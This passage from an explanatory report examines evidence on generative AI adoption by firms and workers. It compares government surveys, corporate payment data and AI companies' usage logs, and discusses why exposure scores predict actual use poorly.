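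The BTOS rate for American firms was no higher than 20% during the same months, but this does not mean that British firms are ahead. An interviewer who explains what AI includes will probably elicit more reports of use than a single question on a web form. Still, a doubling between two surveys on the same topics is strong evidence that use is spreading quickly in Britain too.

### Is use by workers still growing?

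The two main surveys of American workers have produced different results. In one of them, the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in November 2024 to 41% in November 2025 and 45% in May 2026, while the hours each user spent with it stayed about the same.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found instead that adoption at work levelled off during 2025. They surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, and copied their main question on use at work from Bick and colleagues. Adoption reached about 30% by the end of March 2025 and was in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year.

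The two surveys report fairly similar levels of AI use, and small differences in method could explain the gap. For example, they recruit from different online panels, and Hartley and colleagues include workers over 65, who probably use AI less. The trends are harder to reconcile. In the Real-Time Population Survey, use at work grew fastest in the autumn of 2025, when the survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a plateau.

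Other evidence suggests that workers were still taking up AI. The BTOS rate rose through most of 2026 while the survey's question stayed the same. The BTOS counts firms, however, so it doesn't measure how many workers use AI inside them. Adoption may have paused in late 2025, but there is little reason to think it had reached its ceiling.

Adoption also differs by country and by workers' education and income. In Hartley and colleagues' 2025 surveys, fewer than 25% of workers used generative AI in Italy, Canada and Japan, compared with about 40% or more in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia. Among Americans with graduate degrees or incomes above $200,000, the rate was close to 50%, about twice that of workers without a college degree.

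### Breadth and depth

All of these rates measure breadth (how many firms or workers use AI at all) rather than depth (how much of their work they do with it).

A large share of workers can use AI while spending little of their working time on it. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The median user in Hartley and colleagues' survey spent five hours a week with it. If 37% of workers use AI for five hours of a 40-hour week, they spend about 4.6% of all working hours with it. This estimate is rough because some users spend far more time than the median.

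Bick and colleagues describe current adoption of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". Some workers use it in most occupations, but the share who do exceeds 70% in only one in six detailed occupations. People with the same job therefore often differ in whether they use AI.

Hours per user have stayed about the same, so the total time Americans spend with AI has grown mainly because more people use it. New users tend to start with a few simple tasks, which pulls the average down, so the average could stay flat even if experienced users were finding new uses and spending more time with AI every quarter.

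Hours of use also become a worse measure of depth as AI does more of the work alone, and a forecaster who looked only at hours could mistake growing delegation for declining use. A worker who spends an hour improving a report with a chatbot records an hour of use, while one who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then writes the report records only ten minutes, despite handing over much more of the work.

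### What payment data add

Payment records don't depend on what respondents remember or count as AI. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that adoption by this measure rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026. The Census rate at the end of that period was less than half of Ramp's.

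The sample explains much of the difference. It covers more than 85,000 Ramp customers, and firms that choose a young financial technology company probably adopt other new software early too. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses", which overstates what the data can support. The same article notes that Ramp's index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how much a business uses what it buys. The index is therefore best read as evidence that paid use is growing among Ramp's customers.

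A selected sample can produce an even higher rate. Benaich also cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said at least one part of their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

Payments are more useful as evidence of how deeply firms have adopted AI. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July 2026, while the top 10% spent around $650. The top 1% spent more than 600 times as much as the typical company, which implies that the typical company spent no more than about $12 per employee.

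Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when businesses use tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Token use was steady from Monday to Friday and fell sharply at the weekend, as other corporate card spending does. This suggests that AI agents were not doing a growing share of work around the clock, since that should have raised weekend use.

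This weekday pattern is good evidence that people still start most of the AI work that Ramp's customers pay for, but weaker evidence that they supervise it. An AI system that handles refund requests would also be busiest on weekdays if customers mostly wrote then, even if nobody checked its decisions. The same is true of an agent that a programmer starts on Monday morning and leaves to work alone until lunch.

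### Use that surveys miss

Early workplace surveys found considerable AI use that managers had not approved or did not know about. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives themselves now report high adoption.

That argument works for the Atlanta Fed's executives but not for the businesses in the BTOS. In the 2026 supplement, firms that said their workers used AI for tasks had 41% of all employees. In the same winter, 41% of workers reported using generative AI. If the firms' answers were complete, everyone at those firms would have to be using it. Even a rate of 36%, which is closer to what Hartley and colleagues found, would require almost nine in ten of their workers to use it. That is implausible because fewer than half the workers in most occupations do.

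Either many businesses don't know what their staff do with AI, or the workers who answer online surveys use it more than other workers do. The gap may also be partly because the BTOS covers only businesses with employees, while the worker surveys include government employees and the self-employed. This evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

AI built into other software is even harder to count. The Census Bureau interviewed businesses that had answered no to its old question and found that some were using AI tools that came with their ordinary software. The broader question probably captures more of this use, but only if respondents recognise the feature as AI. Payment data also omit this use, because the software's price includes the AI.

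Much of this embedded use may matter little. Millions of people have a button for shortening emails and never press it. But some embedded use involves more delegation than a chatbot does. If an accounting program sorts invoices and flags suspicious payments automatically, nobody has to write a prompt, and staff may look only at the exceptions. A manager who thinks of the program as accounting software will report that the business doesn't use AI, even though it has delegated this work to AI.

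## What do AI companies' usage logs show, and whom do they miss?

Usage logs include much AI use that no manager would think to report in a survey. Anthropic used its own logs to build a measure called observed exposure. By this measure, coverage of computer and mathematical work is 33%, compared with a theoretical 94%. The measure depends on how accurately Anthropic labels the conversations, and it includes only the work that people bring to Claude.

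### From a conversation to a task

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The study analysed over four million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, with software designed to protect users' privacy.

An automated classifier assigns each conversation to the O\*NET task that fits it best. If someone pastes in a program and asks why it crashes, the classifier might choose a task about correcting software errors, which O\*NET lists under computer programmers. The conversation then counts towards programmers' work, even if the user was a teacher fixing a script that sorts pupils into classes.

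Anthropic (2026) also has Claude estimate from the anonymised transcripts whether each request was for work, coursework or personal purposes, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether it succeeded. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026, about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

The company also separates automation from augmentation. It counts use as automation when the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and takes the result, or when the user asks for changes, such as a more casual version of an email. A user who asks for changes must have read the first draft, so "automation" in these data does not mean that nobody checked the result. In the first release, Handa and colleagues classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation.

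### How Anthropic calculates observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the usage data with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Take the tasks that a language model could speed up, alone or with added software.
2. Keep those with enough work-related use in Claude's logs, and count the rest as zero.
3. Give fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight.
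4. Average the results over each occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

In simplified form:

observed exposure = sum over tasks of t(i) × c(i) × w(i)

where t(i) is the share of working time spent on task *i*, c(i) is 1 if the task is feasible and has enough recorded use and 0 otherwise, and w(i) is 1 for automation and 0.5 for augmentation.

Suppose clerks spend 16 hours a week entering data, 8 writing letters, 10 reconciling accounts and 6 receiving visitors. Claude's users automate data entry and work with Claude to write letters. Reconciling accounts is feasible but rare in the logs, and receiving visitors isn't feasible.

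observed exposure = (16 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 10 × 0 + 6 × 0) / 40 = 50%

Tasks that AI could feasibly do take up 85% of these clerks' time, and tasks with enough recorded use take up 60%. The score would be the same even if a particular clerk had never opened Claude.

Counting augmentation at half weight also widens the gap between 94% and 33%. If all the recorded use in computer and mathematical occupations were augmentation, tasks with enough use would take up 66% of working time. So at least 28 of the 61 percentage points come from feasible tasks without enough recorded use, and up to 33 could come from the weighting.

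Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations that score zero. Lee and colleagues calculate that the median score across 756 occupations rounds to 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People use Claude almost entirely for tasks that exposure measures rate as feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of observed tasks, counted by usage, fell into categories that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, 68% with a language model alone and the other 29% with added software. GPT-4 had rated only a little over half of all tasks as exposed, so use is far more concentrated on those tasks than it would be by chance. But the 97% figure doesn't measure how many feasible tasks people use Claude for, and it doesn't test the ratings of tasks that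 nobody has tried.

### What a usage threshold can show

When a task passes the threshold, some people evidently use Claude for that kind of work. The threshold can't show how many workers or employers do so, or what they do with the answers.

A task may have too few conversations in a sample of Claude usage to count because nobody uses AI for it, the people who do it prefer ChatGPT, their employer's software runs on another company's model, or too few people do it. Suppose a task needs 100 conversations in the sample to count. If a million people do a task and one in 5,000 asks Claude about it once, the sample has 200 conversations and the task counts. If only 200 people do another task and 80 of them ask Claude about it once, the task doesn't count, although its rate of use is 2,000 times higher.

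Observed exposure can therefore be too low or too high. It misses work that people do with other companies' AI, but it also counts a task for a whole occupation even if only a small minority of its members use Claude for it. And if the threshold stays fixed while Claude gains customers, more tasks will pass it even if nobody changes how they work.

### What Claude's users report

For its June 2026 index report, Anthropic linked the usage data to a survey. The researchers sampled up to 20 recent sessions from each respondent and excluded people with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 linked respondents. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all".

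Each occupation's average answer, which Anthropic calls reported exposure, generally fell between its observed and theoretical exposure. Anthropic suggests that reported exposure is higher than observed exposure partly because the survey reached heavier users, and because not everyone performs every task in their occupation. The wording of the question may matter even more, because it asked what AI could do, not what respondents used it for. The answers are therefore closer to users' own exposure ratings than to a measure of adoption, and they don't prove that people use AI for more work than the logs contain.

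Workers with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned tasks that need judgment and knowledge of the situation, which a task list may describe poorly.

The survey also showed that the logs alone would give the impression that managers hardly use Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved tasks that the classifier assigned to management. This is most likely because managers use Claude for writing, analysis and other work that O\*NET lists under different occupations.

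Anthropic's respondents are not typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

The same report compares how much people delegate in different products. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, where an AI agent writes programs and carries out other long tasks, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output.

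About two thirds of this difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

Better models can't explain all of this difference, which was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model families. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. If so, an employer could increase delegation by changing its software, without waiting for more capable AI. But people choose their tools, and someone who already wants to hand over a whole task is more likely to open Claude Code, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same person would delegate after switching. A single prompt also doesn't mean that the user published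 the article unread.

### Do other companies' logs agree?

Anthropic last updated the index's data on 26 June 2026, and its later studies cover narrower groups. One from November suggests that even within one profession, a task's share of Claude use can differ from its share of working time. Across 207,049 sessions, data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' use of Claude, while Anthropic estimated that it took up 27.6% of their working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

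OpenAI's data support the idea that the setting affects delegation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. The shift towards agents was smallest among individual customers, larger in organisations and largest among OpenAI's own staff. The staff have no usage limits, know the models well and share advice with each other, so the researchers present them as a view of the frontier rather than of a typical organisation.

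Bick and colleagues compared usage data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with their own survey of workers. For each source, they calculated how AI use was distributed across O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which group similar detailed activities. Google has also mapped use of its Gemini models to O\*NET tasks, but Bick and colleagues could not include it because the task-level data are not public.

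| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Worker survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Worker survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Worker survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The correlations between shares are all below 0.4. The rankings are more similar, especially among the three companies, so the sources differ less in which activities are common than in how common the top few are. A single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data.

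The clearest case is "Edit written materials or documents", which accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data, although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Many more people edit, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A classifier given a paragraph and a request to improve it, but not the user's job, will tend to assign the generic label. The largest category in Anthropic's data is designing computer systems or applications, at 16.7%, and in Microsoft's it is gathering information, at 23.2%. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey.

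The error affects occupations as well as tasks. If lawyers and nurses ask Claude to edit their documents, the classifier may credit that use to occupations that list editing as a separate task. Those occupations then look more exposed than they are, while legal and nursing tasks may fall below the threshold. Bick and colleagues warn that occupation scores based on such labels, including observed exposure, are likely inaccurate.

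Correct labels would still not turn a task's share of chats into an adoption rate. Bick and colleagues break the number of chats about a task into three parts:

C(t) = ω(t) × a(t) × n(t)

Here ω(t) is how much of the task people do, a(t) is the share of it they use AI for, and n(t) is the number of chats they need each time. Suppose people write 1,000 reports in a week, use AI for 10% of them and need ten chats each time. They also translate 100 letters, use AI for 90% of them and need one chat each time. The log contains 1,000 chats about reports and 90 about translations, although people are nine times as likely to use AI for a translation as for a report.

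The companies also count chats differently. OpenAI counts every message as a chat, while Anthropic and Microsoft count a whole conversation as one. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. The Microsoft conversations date from September 2024, and the Anthropic release that Bick and colleagues used is from March 2025, while their survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026.

The survey is an imperfect standard too. Respondents could choose only from ten activities that O\*NET associates with their occupation, and the most common choice was the vague "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures". A chat log may more accurately record what the AI did, such as editing a paragraph, while the survey records what the worker was trying to achieve. Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by basic activities such as writing, instead of by O\*NET's occupational tasks.

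Independent researchers have few ways to settle these questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI developers hold most of the data, and that public collections of chats contain more casual use. In a pilot run by the company, three outside groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, but Anthropic collected the data for them.

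### Whose work appears in the logs?

Even a perfect classifier could label only the conversations that a company has. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure how far Claude's conversations differ from the American workforce. For each occupation they calculate a ratio:

ψ = share of the platform's conversations / share of employment

A ratio above 1 means the occupation's work is overrepresented on the platform. The table shows the shares in February 2026 and the resulting ratios. It separates Claude.ai from the API, through which other software sends requests to Claude. According to Anthropic (2026), the API mostly captures use by businesses.

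| Occupation group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai | Share of API | ψ, Claude.ai | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 6.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
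| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Collecting more conversations would not correct these imbalances. Yin and Ogut describe a score based on a platform's data as

recorded exposure = ψ × true exposure + task selection + random error

where task selection means that people bring some parts of their job to the platform more than others. A larger sample reduces only the random error. Suppose two occupations both have a true exposure of 40%, but one has a ψ of 2 and the other 0.5. Without the other two terms, their recorded exposures are 80% and 20%. Ten times as many conversations would give more precise estimates of the same wrong figures.

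To find out how much this matters for research on jobs, Yin and Ogut repeated one statistical analysis with different usage data. They used 13.1 million records of American workers from 2015 to 2024 to compare changes in employment after 2022 between more and less exposed occupations. With the earliest Claude.ai data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest Claude.ai data and the same employment records, the fall was 0.22 points.

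Yin and Ogut also calculated Anthropic's measure separately for Claude.ai and the API. In all three releases that allowed the comparison, the estimated effect on employment was negative with Claude.ai data and positive with API data. None of the positive estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, which weakens the evidence from this change of sign. When they used raw conversation shares instead of Anthropic's measure, the estimates were negative and statistically significant for both channels.

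Yin and Ogut attribute the change of sign to the two channels' different users, since the models and the classifier are the same. But programs can send requests through the API without a person typing each one, so the API data also reflect which work businesses choose to automate.

Yin and Ogut then corrected for the imbalance by dividing each occupation's score by its ψ. With Anthropic's measure, this reduced the estimated effect on employment by 93% and left it indistinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose conversations resemble the workforce more closely, the effect shrank by 42% and remained significant. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers also replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the exposure ranking.

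The correction probably goes too far for observed exposure. Dividing by ψ assumes that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its share of conversations, but further conversations don't raise a task's score once it has passed Anthropic's threshold. Dividing the 33% for computer and mathematical occupations by 9.5 would leave about 3.5%, which is hard to believe when 48% of workers in that group already used generative AI at work in late 2024. Dividing by ψ also favours large occupations. Yin and Ogut note that a score made only of conversation shares would rank occupations by size. The 93% is therefore better treated as a sign that the original estimate is fragile than as a measure of how wrong it was.

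The ratio also reflects both who uses Claude and how the classifier labels their requests. Management has a ψ of only 0.6 on Claude.ai, yet managers were heavily overrepresented among the people who answered Anthropic's survey. Some workers who seem to be missing from the logs do use Claude, but the classifier assigns their requests to other occupations.

Yin and Ogut's broader objection holds even if their correction is imperfect, because conversations come only from work that people still bring to the platform. Reweighting occupations can't add data on people who don't use AI or on work that has left the platform. Suppose an insurer replaces claims clerks who use Claude every day with an automated system that runs on another company's model. Claude's logs then contain less claims work, and the clerks' observed exposure may fall just as AI takes over their jobs.

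A rise in an occupation's usage score does not necessarily mean that people in that occupation are using AI more, because a new product can attract different customers. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter when ranked by Claude.ai use. The share of computer and mathematical work rose from 28% to 36% by August 2025, after Anthropic launched Claude Code, and then fell to 32%.

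### Instructions written for agents

Lee and colleagues measured delegation using skill files from GitHub. A skill file is evidence of a stronger commitment than a single chat, because an agent can follow its instructions repeatedly. The researchers started with 3.8 million files gathered in July 2026 and removed those that were unusable, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work.

They converted the description of each file, and each O\*NET task, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the similarity between every file and every task, averaged the results for each task, and combined these averages into occupation scores, giving important tasks more weight. Because every file counts towards every task, a large share of the files cannot end up under a single label such as "editing". The drawback is that an occupation scores highly when its tasks resemble the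 average file, so a few excellent agents for dentists would barely raise dentists' score.

Programmers and software testers ranked highest, but management analysts came third and technical writers sixth. Scores rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among those that require at least a master's degree, even after the researchers accounted for differences in Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. The results were similar for a separate collection of about 53,000 files from the Manus Skills Marketplace, so they don't depend on GitHub alone.

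Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores of highly paid professionals. Their work may depend on judgment that they can't write down in advance, or they may be able to write it down but choose not to, because they have enough independence to protect their expertise. If the gap closes as agents improve, the first explanation is probably right; otherwise, the second is more likely.

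The researchers could not observe how often anyone runs the agents, so a file that an agent follows every night counts the same as one its author tried once and forgot.

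## Where do exposure scores and actual use part ways?

Exposure scores are fairly good at predicting which occupations use AI most, but poor at predicting which workers use it. Researchers can't test either prediction with usage logs alone, because the logs leave out people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues compared exposure with reported use in the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers both users and non-users. The largest shortfalls are in office jobs such as receptionist and bank teller, where far fewer workers use generative AI than their exposure suggests.

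### When does a worker use AI for a task?

The comparison pools four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, covering about 14,000 workers. On average, respondents performed 4.7 of the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important in their occupation. Occupations' adoption rates correlated at about 0.8 between waves, so the differences between occupations are mostly not due to chance. Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound, because respondents may not notice AI built into other software.

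To interpret the results, they assume that worker *i* uses AI for task *t* when the gain exceeds the cost:

g(t) > μ(t) + ξ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here g(t) is the productivity gain from using AI for the task. The cost has three parts. The first, μ(t), applies to everyone who does the task, for example because of a ban on sharing confidential data. The second, ξ(i), applies to all of a worker's tasks, for example because they lack computer skills. The third, ε(i,t), covers whatever makes AI easier or harder to use for this worker on this task.

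A task can have the same exposure score for two people even though only one of them uses AI for it. Suppose AI would double the speed at which two legal secretaries draft letters, a gain of 100%. The letters contain client data, which creates a drawback equivalent to 40 percentage points of that gain for each secretary. The first secretary has used AI for a year, and her personal drawbacks add 30 points. Her total of 70 is less than the gain, so she uses AI. The second has never tried it, and his personal drawbacks add 80 points. His total of 120 exceeds the gain, so he drafts the letters without AI.

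An exposure score estimates only the gain, g(t), so it can fail to predict use when the costs tied to the task or the worker are high, or when the estimate of the gain is wrong. The rule also assumes that the worker decides whether to adopt AI. An employer's ban can count as a very high cost, but the rule doesn't cover a firm that automates a task without involving the worker.

### How well exposure predicts use

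Bick and colleagues compared adoption rates with six exposure scores. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score explains. Only the scores from Eloundou and colleagues exist for individual tasks.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock) | 0.6% | – |
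| Alpha (Eloundou and colleagues) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Patents (Webb) | 22.8% | – |
| Beta (Eloundou and colleagues) | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Zeta (Eloundou and colleagues) | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Abilities (Felten, Raj and Seamans) | 52.9% | – |

The paper's introduction gives the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, but the chart shows 0.6% for the machine learning score, so the lower figure should be about 0.6%.

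Alpha probably does badly because it counts only what a text-only chatbot of 2023 could do alone. Zeta assumes additional software, much of which now exists. The abilities score predates ChatGPT, so it is less clear why it does best. It may partly identify jobs held by educated people who work at a computer all day and would readily take up new software even for a modest gain. If so, the score predicts adoption well partly because it reflects how much effort workers need to adopt new software.

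Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Who Adopts AI?*, that the choice of score matters. Scores based on AI's benchmark results predicted adoption better than those based on patents or focused on language models.

Predicting whether a particular person uses AI is much harder. A worker's occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation between workers, and zeta explains 8.1%. Occupation can still matter when it explains a small share of the variation. If two equally large occupations had adoption rates of 20% and 70%, occupation would explain only about 25% of the variation between their workers.

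variation between occupations = 0.25² = 0.0625

total variation between workers = 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

share explained by occupation = 0.0625 / 0.2475 = 25%

Even a 50-point difference in adoption rates between the two occupations explains only a quarter of the variation in use, because each contains both users and non-users. Occupation could explain all of the variation only if everyone in an occupation made the same choice, but 40% of detailed occupations have adoption rates between 20% and 50%.

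Bick and colleagues examined 55,634 pairs of a worker and a task they perform. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether the worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Accounting for each worker's general tendency to use AI across their tasks raises it to 44%.

If two accountants both write reports and analyse data, often one uses AI for both tasks and the other for neither. A worker's baseline captures anything that is constant across their tasks, including their occupation and their employer's rules. If a bank blocks every chatbot, all its tellers will have a low baseline, however keen they are to use AI. The jump to 44% is therefore evidence that barriers tend to apply to a person's whole job, but it doesn't show whether those barriers come from the worker or the workplace.

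Some of the difference between workers seems to come from practice. To test this, the researchers predicted each worker's AI use on their other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. They estimated that a 10-point rise in use on a worker's other tasks raises use on a given task by 5.4 to 7.0 points. This assumes that people who are keen on AI don't tend to choose jobs with more tasks suited to it. The researchers could control for broad occupation groups, but people within detailed occupations had tasks too similar for the test to work, so some of the estimated effect may still reflect job choice.

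### The largest misses

Bick and colleagues calculated the adoption rate typical for each occupation's zeta score. They fitted these predicted rates to actual adoption, so the differences between predicted and actual rates average about zero. The differences show which occupations are unusual, but not how far use falls short of exposure overall, because the predicted rate is not the share of tasks that are exposed.

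| Occupation | Predicted share of workers using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Information security analysts | 57.3% | 85.4% |
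| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Four occupations share a predicted use of 61.0%, the highest among those with large prediction errors, probably because all their tasks count as exposed under zeta. If so, the exposure score for medical secretaries is over 80 points higher than their actual use, while their predicted use is 44 points higher.

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker computer skills and less incentive to adopt AI, and that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential data also limit their use of it. Exposure ratings may be wrong too. O\*NET breaks a receptionist's job into messages, appointments and records, which a language model could handle quickly. But the receptionist also has to be at the desk when visitors arrive, so saving ten minutes on messages is worth little.

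Chief executives and security analysts use AI more than predicted, which Bick and colleagues attribute to their greater freedom to decide how they work. A high adoption rate can still coincide with light use, as it did among the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed.

The 61% figure for construction equipment operators warrants more caution. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. If half of 20 respondents use AI, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With samples that small, a list of the largest misses will tend to select occupations where chance produced an extreme result. An online panel may also recruit machine operators who are unusually comfortable with computers.

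The gaps between predicted and actual use follow a clearer pattern for tasks. Among people who prescribe medical treatments or devices, 5% use AI for it, compared with a predicted 26%. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, the figures are 8% and 28%. Yet 50% of people who research laws and precedents use AI for that, well above the predicted 28%. Legal research is preparation that a lawyer can correct before anyone relies on it, while a prescription or compliance check is itself the point at which someone takes responsibility. This fits the researchers' view that regulation, privacy and liability restrain use in the medical and compliance tasks.

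### Customer service representatives and data entry keyers

Computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers have the three highest scores in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, at 74.5%, 70.1% and 67.1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the worker survey, 81% of programmers use generative AI for their jobs, but only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers do.

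These figures can both be correct because observed exposure is a share of working time, while the survey rate is a share of workers. If 300 of 1,000 representatives have Claude handle all their tasks and the other 700 never open it, the survey rate is 30%. Observed exposure is still 100% if those 300 generate enough conversations for every task to pass Anthropic's usage threshold.

Another explanation is that firms have automated customer service with software that the representatives never touch. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) provide some support for this in *Labor market impacts of AI*, where they report that the main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in traffic from Anthropic's API. A program that answers customers directly would produce this traffic without any representative using AI. The explanation has less support for data entry keyers, because the paper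 reports heavy automation of reading documents and entering the data but doesn't say whether this happens through the API.

Surveys of firms suggest that such replacement is still uncommon. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the Census Bureau's 2026 supplement, 10.1% of American businesses that use AI had replaced an employee task with it, or about 1.8% of all businesses. A larger share of AI users, 16.1%, had replaced existing software or equipment. Some customer service AI has therefore probably replaced phone menus and scripted chatbots rather than people. Still, replacement at a few large call-centre operators could affect many representatives.

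Unemployment data provide a weaker test. If firms had quietly automated most of the work in highly covered occupations, more of those workers should be looking for jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to workers whose occupations score zero. They found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the two groups since ChatGPT's release, and estimate that their method could detect a change of about one percentage point. Large job losses confined to customer service might not show up in a group as broad as the top quarter. They also found that 22- to 25-year-olds were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely significant.

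Other explanations fit the figures equally well. Some API requests may come from software that representatives use to suggest replies or summarise calls, which they may not think of as generative AI. A survey of employed people also leaves out representatives who lost their jobs to AI. And the classifier may count work from other occupations as customer service, as when a plumber asks Claude to help answer an unhappy customer. "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" accounts for at least 7% of use in Microsoft's data, which suggests that it may be one of the broad labels applied to requests from many occupations.

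Hidden automation therefore plausibly explains part of the gap, at least for customer service, but the difference in units could produce the whole gap on its own. To settle the question, a researcher would need to know what share of customer enquiries AI resolves alone and how that share has changed alongside the number of representatives.

### Evidence from Europe

Two 2026 studies of European workers use surveys from 2024, so they describe an early stage of adoption. *From Exposure to Adoption* draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Of these workers, 12% used generative AI for their jobs, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%.

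Exposure predicted AI use more strongly among graduates, in jobs with more abstract work such as analysis and problem-solving, and where employees had a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size made no clear difference. The finding about employees' say comes from different people and a different kind of survey than Bick and colleagues used, and it supports their suggestion that freedom at work encourages adoption. In both studies, however, people with more say may differ in other ways that make them more likely to try AI.

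In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that exposure is the wrong basis for predicting adoption because it ignores workers' pay and productivity. A highly exposed task may stay with a person who does it well for modest pay. The researchers estimate workers' productivity relative to their pay, convert exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity, and infer the cost of using AI for each task from who uses it. The resulting index explains almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two methods give substantially different predictions for about 30% of workers.

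The index explains adoption better than the exposure score partly because the researchers infer its AI costs from adoption data, which the exposure score doesn't use. A fairer test would use costs estimated from one year's data to predict adoption in a later year.

The European studies also seem to disagree about how well exposure predicts AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* calls exposure a strong predictor, while Lindenlaub and colleagues describe its link with reported AI use in Germany as weak. Both can be right, because adoption can rise steeply with exposure on average while individual occupations lie far above or below the trend, as receptionists and chief executives do in the United States.

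### Why firms say they don't use AI

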